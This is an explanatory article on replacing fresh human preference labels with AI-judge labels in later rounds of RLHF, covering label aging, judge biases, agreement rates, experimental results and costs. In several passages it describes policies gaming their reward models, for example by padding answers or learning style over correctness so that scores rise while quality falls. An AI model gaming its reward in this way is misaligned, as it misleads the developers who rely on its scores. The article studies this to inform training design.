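# Using AI Judges in Place of Fresh Human Labels in Later Rounds of Preference Training

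## Background: why each training round needs new preference labels, and who can supply them

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. Someone picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. This procedure is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually run it in rounds, each with new answers from the latest version of the model and new choices between them. Human choices are slow and expensive to collect, so in many pipelines another language model makes most of the later ones.

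Later rounds of training need new preference labels, though a developer who has already paid for a million comparisons might expect to reuse them.

### From two answers to a trained model

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. By this stage it has already learned to predict text and to imitate example answers. Imitation has limits. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to copy, and that people often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write an ideal answer from scratch. So the policy answers a prompt twice, someone chooses the answer they prefer, and that choice is recorded as a preference label. Because the label is relative, the policy can still learn from the pair when both answers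 are wrong, a possibility Lambert (2026) notes in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Nobody can label every answer that a policy gives during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model to the labels they have. This is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, the score r(A) of an answer A. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to labels:

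P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that minimise the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the labelled pairs. This loss is large when the model scores a rejected answer well above the chosen one.

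Then the policy trains against the reward model. It answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The algorithm does not maximise the bare score, though. It maximises

r(A) − β · log( π(A) / π_ref(A) )

where π(A) is the probability that the policy now gives answer A, π_ref(A) is the probability under a reference model (normally the policy as it stood before this training), and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that training has made ten times likelier loses 2.3β from its score. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far a policy has moved. The penalty is there because reward models are imperfect. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may wander far from its starting point and exploit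 the reward model's weaknesses.

Some pipelines skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They rely on the same labels, which still become outdated as the policy changes.

### Why labels age

A reward model learns from answers the policy gave at the time of labelling, but training then changes the policy's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that the better the optimisation works, the more the policy's output differs from the labelled data, so the reward model ends up scoring a kind of text it was not trained on.

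To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people label 1,000 pairs from the first policy. In 20 of those pairs, one answer contains a lot of confident padding and the other is plain. With so few examples, the reward model wrongly scores the padded answer higher in 15 of the 20. It also disagrees with people on a quarter of the other 980 pairs, which adds 245 errors. The total is 260 errors in 1,000, or 74% accuracy, which is respectable for a reward model.

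Training then leads the policy to give more padded answers, because they earn high scores. Of the next 1,000 pairs, 600 compare a padded answer with a plain one. The unchanged reward model makes 450 errors on those pairs and 100 on the remaining 400, so its accuracy is now 45%, which is below chance.

Accuracy on old data weights each of the reward model's mistakes by how often the old policy gave that kind of answer, whereas in training a mistake matters according to how much score it earns. These weightings differ most when the reward model overrates a rare kind of answer, because a strong optimiser will make that kind common. (If the reward model underrates a good kind of answer, the policy gives it less often, which is a loss, but training does not select for such mistakes.) Fresh labels, meaning preference labels on answers from the current policy, weight mistakes by how often the policy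 now gives each kind of answer. The padded pairs, for example, were 2% of the first batch and would be 60% of the second.

The AI company Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that reward models became less calibrated and less robust at higher scores. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) attributes this to the training data. The labelled answers came from the initial model and mostly deserved low scores, so the reward model had few high-scoring examples to learn from. Anthropic's remedy was to have crowdworkers compare answers from the improved policy, retrain on the new comparisons, and repeat. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on the static dataset. The literature now distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of labels, from online RLHF, which keeps collecting them (*Statistical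 and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

Online collection became routine. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Anthropic and Meta both worked on a roughly weekly cycle. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered over a million human comparisons in 14 weekly batches. In the six rounds that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, Meta trained each reward model on all the preference data available at the time but ran DPO on only the latest batches. Old labels are still evidence of what people like, even when they no longer reflect the policy's current faults.

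The practice has carried over to live products. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) took a Meta social chat model through 15 versions. After deploying each one, they gathered new data and trained reward models before updating the chat model again. It is harder to say how fast labels go out of date, because a reward model can also do worse on newer pairs when those pairs are harder to judge. As a policy improves, its two answers get harder to tell apart, and Llama 2's annotators marked a sharply rising share of pairs as nearly equal. A fair test would use the same new pairs to compare the old reward model with one refitted to fresh labels, since harder pairs lower the accuracy of both.

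### Fresh labels from an AI judge

Collecting fresh labels from people takes weeks, and a policy can change a good deal in that time. Lambert describes a typical contract as delivering data in weekly batches over six weeks, and says that work in high-demand fields such as mathematics is booked weeks in advance.

The substitute is an AI judge, a language model that developers prompt or train to give preference labels or scores. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Lambert calls the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF, is a basic example. The judge receives a prompt, two answers marked A and B, and one or more written principles, then chooses between the answers. In early versions, developers checked which letter the judge gave the higher probability. Newer judges write out their reasoning before they choose. By Lambert's figures, an AI label costs less than a hundredth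 as much as a human one, and it arrives while the answers still come from the current version of the model.

Few developers say what mix of human and AI labels they use. Lambert reports research in which the best results came from sending a set of difficult cases to people and most of the rest to AI, but he says the mix used for the latest models is unknown.

### One round of a hybrid pipeline

A pipeline of this mixed kind goes through the following steps, and it can go wrong at every one of them.

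1. The current policy answers a set of prompts, at least twice each. Prompts that don't resemble real use produce labels about the wrong thing, and near-identical answers produce labels that carry almost no information.
2. The AI judge labels all the pairs. Whatever the judge gets wrong, it may get wrong thousands of times over.
3. People label some of the same pairs, the calibration subset. The share of pairs on which judge and human choose the same answer is the agreement rate. A small subset gives a rough estimate of it. A subset of only the hardest pairs gives a misleading one, unless someone allows for how the pairs were chosen.
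4. Developers use the subset to audit the judge (and stop, or change the judge, if agreement is too low) or to correct it, by estimating how it errs and adjusting for that. Correction assumes that the judge errs on the pairs nobody checked much as it does on the pairs people labelled.
5. The policy trains on the labels, usually through a reward model. Here the danger is overoptimisation: the score goes on rising while true quality stalls or falls.
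6. Developers evaluate the new policy. If the judge that labelled the training data also marks the exam, its errors count as improvements.
7. The next round begins, with a policy whose answers differ from those that people last checked.

Fresh human labels do not make step 5 safe, because they cover the policy as it was at the start of the round, and training then changes it. Nie and colleagues' reward model scored the twelfth version of their model above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, well above the usual range, but in a live test users' engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

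Step 7 adds a difficulty that all-human pipelines don't have, because the judge's agreement with people can now go out of date as well as the reward model. New AI labels update the reward model with examples of the policy's latest answers, but they don't restore the judge's agreement with people. In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, only the reward model can fall behind. Each round's labels come from a gold judge, a larger model that stands in for human preference, so they are correct by definition. A real AI judge, however, may agree with people about the first policy's answers and much less about the fifth's. In AI judging, drift means this growing disagreement.

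### Where the judge comes from

The simplest choice is a fixed outside judge, a strong model that takes no part in the training and keeps the same weights and prompt in every round. If the judge then agrees with people less often on comparable human checks, the likely cause is the policy's new answers, because the judge hasn't changed. Lambert thinks this is enough for most developers, because the leading models already get extensive training as judges. He sees a case for building one's own judge mainly where the task depends on private information. The drawback is that the judge's errors also stay the same, and every round pushes the policy a little further towards them.

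Developers can also retrain the judge in each round so that it learns about kinds of answer that did not exist when the pipeline started. New human labels bring the judge back in line with human preferences, but labels that the pipeline produced itself may reinforce the judge's old mistakes and make it more confident in them.

The policy can also judge itself, writing both answers and then choosing between them. This is convenient, and in principle the judge improves whenever the policy does. Lambert cites findings that language models are inconsistent evaluators and that they rate their own answers above those of other models (self-preference bias). When both answers come from the same policy, this bias need not favour either one. The more serious worry is that the flaw that leads a model to write a bad answer also leads it to pick that answer, with no other judge to catch the mistake.

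### Random noise and judge bias

Human labels are not very consistent either. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%, and its experiments imitate this by flipping a quarter of the labels at random. Such data is still usable for training because random errors do limited damage. Suppose that people with no lapses of attention would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. With a quarter of the labels flipped, A still wins 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). The gap between their Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.85, but A still scores higher. More labels make the estimate steadier. If eleven people label one clear-cut pair independently, each with a 25% chance of error, the majority is right about 97% of the time.

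Judge bias is error that consistently leans in the same direction. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in three quarters of the pairs. Its labels are 75% correct, the same as those of the distracted humans, but it makes the same choice all eleven times it is asked about a pair. A reward model trained on a million of its labels learns, very precisely, that longer is better, so the policy writes longer answers. Before long the extra length is mostly padding, longer answers are no longer better three times out of four, and the judge's accuracy falls even though the judge hasn't changed. An agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a judge is safe to train against. That also depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong and whether the policy can produce more of them.

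Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. I'd take the human half of that loosely, because he also lists many biases in human labels, including preferences for long answers, particular formatting and flattery. An AI judge with the same biases will agree with the calibration subset and pass the audit. Some human disagreement also isn't noise, because two people who choose different answers may both have read carefully and want different things.

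## How well AI labels replace human labels within a single round

A single round is the easiest test for an AI judge, because the policy has had little time to shift towards answers the judge scores wrongly. It is also fairly easy to run. Researchers train one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, then ask people which policy gives better answers. The best-known comparison found the two roughly equal. That comparison and the other experiments below used models from 2023, so their exact rates are out of date. It is still unclear whether a tie after one round predicts a tie after five.

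### From instructions to a label

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used the largest of three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge, without training it specially. The judge's prompt contains instructions, followed by the text and two answers, numbered 1 and 2. The instructions can simply ask for the better answer, or they can define the qualities that matter (coherence, accuracy and coverage for a summary), as a guide for human annotators would. The judge writes a short comparison of the two answers. The researchers add it to the prompt and read off the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as its next word.

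Language models often favour an answer because of where it stands in the prompt, so the judge does all this twice, with the answers in both orders. The label is the average:

p(A) = ½ × [ P(A wins when shown first) + P(A wins when shown second) ]

Suppose a judge without position bias would give A a 62% chance of being better, but a biased judge adds two points to the Bradley-Terry score of whichever answer comes first. The biased judge gives A 92% when A comes first and 18% when A comes second, which averages to 55%. The average still favors A, as it always favors the better answer when position helps both answers equally, but the label is weaker than it should be.

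A label of 55% is a soft label, and the reward model can use it as it stands. With Δ = r(A) − r(B), the loss for the pair becomes

−p(A) · log sigmoid(Δ) − (1 − p(A)) · log sigmoid(−Δ)

and it is smallest when sigmoid(Δ) equals p(A). A 55% label therefore asks for a score gap of only 0.2. A hard label, which records A as the winner and nothing else, would reward ever larger gaps on that pair however close the judge's decision was.

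The wording of the prompt made a modest difference. On summaries, agreement with human labels rose from 76.1% with the plainest prompt to 78.0% with detailed instructions and written reasoning. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement to 69.8%. Averaging over sixteen sampled rationales also lowered it, to 72.8% at the most random setting. The size of the judge mattered far more. The middle-sized PaLM 2 reached 73.8% agreement and the smallest reached 62.7%.

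### The biases that remain

Swapping the order of the answers deals with position bias, which can be large. When Lee and colleagues reversed the answers, their largest judge chose the same position again in 18% of pairs and their smallest in 56%. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran a harder test in which both answers came from GPT-3.5. This test is close to preference training, where the two answers usually come from one policy and differ little. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 46% and an early version of Claude in 24%.

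The procedure does not correct for a judge's preference for longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded copy before the original, so that five items became ten with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

Developers can counter a judge's length preference through its instructions. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, told their judge to favour "helpful and very short" answers, and the trained policy's answers shrank from about 120 tokens (word fragments) to about 40. Human ratings of the answers' quality also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5. Developers still need to know what length people want when they write the instructions.

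The evidence on self-preference from that period is weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude gave its own a win rate about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favor its own answers. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to call this a bias. Such a bias could have mattered in *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), in which a Tencent team used GPT-3.5 to label nine answers per prompt, some written by ChatGPT.

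The judge's largest errors in that study were in assessing correctness. Human checkers reviewed 500 of its labels in each main category. The judge chose the right answer in 78% of pairs on open questions, 56% on mathematics, and 48% on multiple-choice questions, which is no better than chance. It tended to reward detail and style even when the final answer was wrong. Zheng and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-4. The answers it was judging misled it into accepting wrong solutions to simple maths problems in 14 of 20 trials, including problems it could solve when asked separately. Making it reason first cut the failures to 6, and showing it a solution it had worked out beforehand cut them to 3.

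Li and colleagues improved their labels by having the judge first check each final answer against a reference answer. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and the judge compares the reasoning only among correct answers. Pairs of wrong answers get no label. Accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice. Across all categories it rose only from 59% to 68%, because the other tasks, such as summarising and reading comprehension, kept the old procedure and stayed at 57%. Many public datasets include the reference answers this method needs, but people have to write them for private prompts, so some of the human work moves from comparing answers to writing references.

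### Agreement between judges and people

A judge's rate of agreement with human labels means little without the rate at which people agree with each other. Lee and colleagues compared their judge's 78% agreement on summaries with an estimated 73–77% between human annotators, and concluded that the judge does well. The comparison favors the judge because they tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, while the human figure covers the whole dataset, including close calls.

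Zheng and colleagues came closer to a like-for-like comparison, and found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare six models' answers to 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85% of votes, and two humans agreed on 81%. The researchers also counted it as a tie whenever GPT-4's preference changed after they swapped the order of the answers. Excluding ties removed over a third of the votes, presumably including many of the hardest. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice.

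A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it picks the majority's answer more often than a typical person does. Suppose each person independently picks the majority's answer with probability q, the same for every pair of responses. Two people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 81% when q is about 89%. On the same assumptions, a judge that agrees with individuals 85% of the time must pick the majority's answer on about 94% of pairs. It does better than a typical person mainly because it has fewer lapses. But the remaining 6% may be mostly judge bias, which could do more harm in training than a person's lapses.

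The 85% also averages over easy and hard pairs. GPT-4 and the humans almost always agreed when one model was much stronger than the other, but agreement fell to about 70% when the two were evenly matched. The 70% figure is the better guide to preference training, because two answers to the same prompt from a single policy are a closely matched pair.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to current judges. Newer models are much better at mathematics, which probably removes many of the errors that Li and colleagues found. But better policies produce answers that are closer in quality and harder to rank, so a better judge won't necessarily agree with human labels more often. Developers have to measure their own judge's agreement with human labels on their own policy's answers. If at least two people label each pair, developers can compare that rate with how often people agree with each other.

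### What happens to the trained policy

Lee and colleagues took existing collections of human-labelled answer pairs and had the judge label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, and one policy against each reward model. Because the pairs were identical, any difference between the policies should come from who did the labelling. People then compared each policy with the starting model, which had no preference training.

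| Task and measure | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate over the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The adjusted figures estimate how often the policy would win if both answers were equally long. On summaries, more than half of the lead that both the human-trained and AI-trained policies had over the starting model came from writing longer summaries. Compared directly, the two policies tied on summaries (50%) and nearly tied on helpful dialogue (52% for the AI-trained policy). Training on AI labels gave clearly better results than training on human labels only on harmlessness.

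The draw is surprising because the human-trained reward model was right on 79% of summary pairs and the AI-trained one on only 74%, when tested on human labels that neither had seen. Part of the explanation may be that this test used only old summaries, not ones the trained policies wrote.

A judge's rate of agreement with human labels predicts the outcome of training only loosely. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with human labels 62.7% of the time, but training on its labels produced a policy that beat the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly below the 71% for the largest. Averaging over both orders of the responses probably helped. If a judge's preference reverses with the order on half the pairs, its averaged labels for those pairs are near 50%, and these labels have little effect on the reward model, right or wrong. In a separate experiment, however, a prompt change that raised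 agreement by just two points produced a policy that people preferred 59% of the time to the one trained with the original prompt.

Combining human and AI labels brought no benefit. A policy trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone. After adjusting for length, the figures were 61% and 67%. People shown the two policies side by side had no significant preference. This is weak evidence about hybrid pipelines, which have few human labels and many AI ones, because the experiment added AI labels to a large human-labelled dataset that was already sufficient. Lee and colleagues suggest trying a much larger share of AI labels, or training on AI labels first and refining with human ones.

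### Fresh labels and stronger teachers

A developer choosing between labellers in a later round faces a different comparison, because the AI labels would be fresh and the human labels they can afford might be old. Guo and colleagues tested something like this. At every training step, the policy answered each prompt twice, the largest version of PaLM 2 picked the better answer, and the policy learned from that choice by DPO. Their other policies learned from fixed datasets. When raters compared summaries from four policies, they preferred the one trained on fresh AI labels 58% of the time. They preferred the policy trained by DPO on old human labels 7% of the time, the one trained by standard RLHF 6%, and the one trained with a reward model based on old AI labels 3%. The rest were ties.

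That is a far bigger win than any in Lee and colleagues' results, but it doesn't show that AI labels are better than human ones, because only the AI labels were fresh. Testing that would require a policy trained on fresh human labels. Nobody trained one, presumably because a visible change in the policy took about 256,000 samples.

Some of the other experiments help to separate the two factors. Guo and colleagues compared policies trained on fresh AI labels with one trained by DPO on old human labels, using Gemini Pro to score the answers. The policy won 82% of comparisons when the largest PaLM 2 was the judge, but only 36% when the smallest was, so freshness can't make up for a weak judge. When they labelled fresh answers with a reward model trained earlier on AI labels, the policy won under 30% of comparisons with the one that learned from the judge directly. The reward model was out of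 date, but it was also a smaller and less exact copy of the judge, and either fault could explain the loss. The same ambiguity affects a result from Lee and colleagues, in which people preferred a policy trained directly on a small judge's scores to one trained on a reward model fitted to the same judge's labels, by 60% to 40%. The training method also matters. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that DPO and similar methods, which were designed for fixed datasets, are a poor fit for continually updated labels. If so, Guo and colleagues may have gained less from fresh labels than they would have with a better method.

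Improvement over a starting model also depends on how good that model was. Many open models first learn to imitate answers from a cheap model, then learn from the preferences of an expensive one. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suspected that the second step was mostly making up for the poorer answers used in the first. With most of their base models, imitating GPT-3.5 and then training on GPT-4's preferences raised the win rate by more than ten points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But imitating GPT-4's answers to the same prompts did as well or better, and then training on GPT-4's preferences added little. GPT-4 was also the evaluator, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences.

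The proposed explanation is that a policy can only learn from the answers in the pairs. In a toy problem with 100 possible answers, the student's answers clustered around the 40th percentile of quality and the teacher's around the 80th. Feedback improved the student but left it well short of the teacher, because its own pairs contained hardly any excellent answers to reward. The study used no human raters and trained no policy on human labels, so it can't show which labeller is better. It does give a reason to expect diminishing returns. The first round of AI labels may transfer much of the knowledge that a strong judge has and the policy lacks, which would leave less for later rounds to transfer.

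### From one round to several

If AI labels match human labels after one round, we can expect them to match after many only if both leave the policy equally ready for further training. A win rate can't establish this, since two policies can draw while having different faults. Lee and colleagues noticed that their human-trained policy sometimes invented plausible details, while the AI-trained one wrote run-on sentences and ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?", a question that wasn't in the original posts. These were impressions, and a blind check on 70 examples found no significant difference. But if the AI-trained policy does have this fault, human labellers would probably mark it down in the next round, while the AI judge that didn't penalize it the first time may fail to do so again.

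A policy's win rate can also rise while its answers get worse. Li and colleagues asked annotators whether they preferred each answer to 240 test prompts over the starting model's answer, and whether it was satisfactory in its own right, meaning honest, harmless and helpful. Halfway through training on plain AI labels, the policy's win rate was 58%, but the number of satisfactory answers had fallen from 151 to 140. By the late stage, that number had fallen to 131 and the win rate to 54%. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the trained policy added a long commentary that described the poem wrongly. On another prompt, its answer won because it showed the working for a sum that the starting model had also got right.

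The loss of 11 answers in 240 could be partly chance, but the further fall with more training fits the team's explanation that the policy was learning style from a judge that often couldn't recognise a correct answer. The staged labels gave 156 satisfactory answers and a 57% win rate, but the gain did not extend to mathematics, where label accuracy had risen by 24 points. There the policy gave five satisfactory answers out of 20 both before and after training, with either kind of label. Li and colleagues had no human-trained policy for comparison, so human labels might have caused some of the same decline. Judged by win rates alone, the plain AI labels would have looked like a success.

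Small differences can also add up over several rounds. In Lee and colleagues' direct comparison on summaries, the AI-trained policy beat the human-trained policy 50% of the time before adjusting for length and 47% after, which they reasonably treat as a draw. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 47% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.12. If that gap were real and the AI-trained policy fell behind by the same amount in each of five rounds, the total gap would be 0.6, and the AI-trained policy would win only 35% of comparisons. The data don't show that this happens, but they can't rule it out either, because the results don't distinguish 47% from 50%.

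How researchers choose the final policy also limits what they can learn from a single round. Lee and colleagues saved several versions during training, had a language model compare four high-scoring ones with the starting model, looked at a dozen examples by hand and kept the best version. This sensible practice selects a version from before any serious decline. A pipeline with many rounds keeps training from that version and may reach the decline that the selection avoided.

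A direct test would train two copies of the same starting model for several rounds, one with fresh human labels and the other with fresh AI labels. After every round, people would rate both models' responses for correctness and preference. People would also need to label a sample of the AI-labeled pairs each round to measure how often the AI judge agrees with them. Without that measurement, researchers couldn't tell whether a widening gap between the models came from falling agreement or from the same small disadvantage repeated each round, and the two call for different remedies.

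## What substitution saves

Estimates of how many times cheaper an AI label is than a human one range from about 10 to more than 1,000, partly because what counts as one label varies. All of these estimates are for a judge working alone. In a hybrid pipeline, people still label some of the pairs, and that small share can cost more than all of the judge's work.

### Where the ratios come from

Lee and colleagues estimated $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one. For the AI label they used GPT-4's price at the time, $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written, although their labels came from PaLM 2. An average pair of summaries needed a prompt of 830 tokens and 61 tokens of written reasoning, and the judge saw each pair in both orders:

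2 × (830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000) = $0.057

The estimate for a human label uses the price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and its two summaries average 304 words, so a human label costs $0.67, about 12 times as much as an AI label.

That sum covers reading the prompt once in each order, but the judge reads it again, with its reasoning attached, before choosing. If the provider charged full price for both readings, the AI label would cost $0.11 and the ratio would be 6. The human price is also somewhat low, because it covers only one annotator and, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out the costs of training and expertise.

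In Li and colleagues' study, the AI judge cost ¥0.35 per prompt, and human labelling cost ¥6.3 per pair of answers. Each prompt had nine answers, and therefore 36 pairs, so the judge cost about ¥0.01 per pair. Human labelling cost roughly 650 times as much, but that price covered three annotators. A single annotator would cost about 220 times as much as the judge. The team puts the human cost of a whole prompt at about ¥150, but 36 pairs at ¥6.3 come to ¥227, and they don't explain the gap. Annotators may not have needed to compare all 36 pairs, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. Extra checks against reference answers made the judge much more accurate on mathematics and added only ¥0.03 per prompt.

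Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt, and the price of an AI label from a model such as GPT-4o at less than $0.01. Lambert does not derive these figures.

| Estimate | AI label, per pair | Human label, per pair | Ratio | Costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | $0.057 | $0.67 (one annotator) | 12 | Training annotators, hiring experts, setting up the judge |
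| Li and colleagues | ¥0.01 | ¥6.3 (three annotators) | 650 | Writing reference answers, designing the judge's instructions, checking its labels |
| Lambert | under $0.01 | $1 to over $10 | 100 to over 1,000 | Managing vendors, discarded labels, designing and auditing the judge |

The omitted costs of human labels can be large. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, and says buyers should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. If a quarter of the labels bought at $1 are unusable, each usable one costs $1.33. He also thinks millions of dollars' worth of data probably never reaches a final model. The omitted costs of AI labels are mostly fixed, such as writing and testing the judge's instructions, and they matter less as the number of labels grows. Auditing is an exception because the developer has to pay people again in every round.

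### When people still label a share

Suppose the judge labels every pair and people label a share h of them as well. The average cost of a comparison is then

c = c_AI + h × c_human

where c_AI and c_human are the prices of one AI label and one human label. The table uses $0.01 and $1.

| Share that people label (h) | Cost per comparison | Times cheaper than all-human labels | Times cheaper if the judge were free |
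|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.01 | 100 | no limit |
| 1% | $0.02 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | $0.06 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | $0.21 | 5 | 5 |

The judge and the people cost the same when the human share, h, equals c_AI / c_human, which is 1% here. Above that share, most of the money goes to people, and a cheaper judge helps less as the share grows. At 5%, a comparison is 17 times cheaper than with human labels alone. A free judge would raise that only to 20 times, while halving the human share would raise it to 29. RLTHF, a method for choosing which pairs people should label, needs 6–7% of the usual human labelling, which would make a comparison about 13 times cheaper at these prices.

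When the judge is very cheap, even a small amount of human labeling can make up most of the cost. Li and colleagues had 18,500 training prompts, or 666,000 pairs, and at ¥0.35 per prompt the judge's labels for all of them would cost about ¥6,500. If the human check of 500 pairs per main category came to 2,000 pairs at ¥6.3 each, it would cost ¥12,600, almost twice as much as the judge's labels, although it covers only 0.3% of the pairs. Human labels for every pair would cost about 650 times as much as the judge's labels alone, but only about 220 times as much as the judge's labels and the human check together.

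An audit doesn't have to grow with the round, however. A random sample of 1,000 pairs estimates the agreement rate to within about three percentage points, whether the round has 20,000 pairs or 200,000. Those 1,000 pairs are 5% of the smaller round, where the saving is 17-fold, and 0.5% of the larger one, where it is 67-fold. A developer who also sends difficult pairs to people can't expect the saving to grow as much, because the number of difficult pairs increases with the size of the round.

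The human share is also an average over rounds, so labelling 20% of the pairs in one round out of four, and none in the others, costs the same as labelling 5% in every round. Measuring how often people agree with each other requires at least two people to label each pair, which at least doubles the cost of human labelling. With a 5% human share, using two people per pair reduces the saving from a factor of 17 to a factor of 9.

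The formula assumes that a developer can buy any number of human labels at a fixed price. According to Lambert, vendors prioritize large orders and customers who may become large. A developer who wants 1,000 labels every few weeks, at short notice, may have to pay well over the usual rate or keep annotators on staff. The formula also ignores how much information an AI label carries compared with a human one, so making each comparison 17 times cheaper does not necessarily make the same improvement in the policy 17 times cheaper.

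### Judges that score every answer

The one-cent price applies when the judge gives a fairly short verdict on each pair in a fixed batch and a reward model, which is cheap to run, scores the answers during training. Some developers have the judge score every answer instead. This avoids an outdated reward model, but they pay for a judgment each time the policy answers, and the cost can be substantial if the judge also reasons at length.

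*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of judges that mark answers to medical questions against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. Claude Opus 4.6, with medium reasoning and one criterion per call, used about 12 calls and 21,000 tokens per answer and cost $133 per 1,000 answers. GPT-5.5 cost $100. Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, cost $0.45 with less reasoning and up to three criteria per call. Opus used about four times as many tokens as Gemma, so most of the 296-fold difference in their cost comes from the price per token.

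For a training run with 96,000 answers, those prices come to about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Scoring two answers with Opus costs about $0.27. If that price replaces the $0.01 in the formula, a pipeline with a 5% human share is only 3 times cheaper than all-human labels at $1, and the judge accounts for most of the cost. This comparison somewhat understates the savings, because a doctor's opinion on two medical answers would cost more than $1.

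Plesner and colleagues could not afford to train with the most expensive judges, so they used those judges only to grade the trained policies. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average one point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge tested in each setting. But they picked Gemma after seeing the results, and a developer choosing in advance could do worse. Measuring agreement with the expensive judges would not have been enough to choose a good training judge. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with those judges about equally well, yet training on Qwen3 8B's scores made the policy worse. Only language models graded the policies, so the experiment can't be used to detect a bias that the cheap and expensive judges share.

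Developers who run the judge on their own hardware use GPU-hours instead of paying fees. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a judge with 117 billion parameters lengthened training by a third, from 8.8 hours to 11.7. The judge also raised the number of GPUs from four to five, so total use rose by two thirds, from 35 GPU-hours to 59. In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025), a run cost $216 with a 72-billion-parameter judge and $85 with a simple measure of text similarity instead.

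An AI judge can cost much less than fresh human labels. *Writing-RL* (2025) spent about $53.50 on provider fees for its judge, Qwen-Plus, over a complete training run. It chose Qwen-Plus partly because the model responded quickly and agreed with people about as often as DeepSeek-R1 did (75% against 76%).

Another way to save compute is to train small judges for the task. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trained a model to check factual claims, replaced a 32-billion-parameter judge with eight tiny ones. A run then took 48 GPU-hours instead of 240, and accuracy fell by half a point. Training the tiny judges took another 24 GPU-hours, so a developer who retrains them in every round saves 70% per round, compared with 80% in rounds that reuse them.

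*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the judge's written verdicts with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. The probe's judgments took 2.3 hours of computing time, compared with 25 for a larger judge that wrote out its verdicts. The policy trained with the probe also scored higher, at 0.643 against 0.594. However, GPT-4o both supplied the probe's training labels and scored the final policies, which may have favoured the probe.

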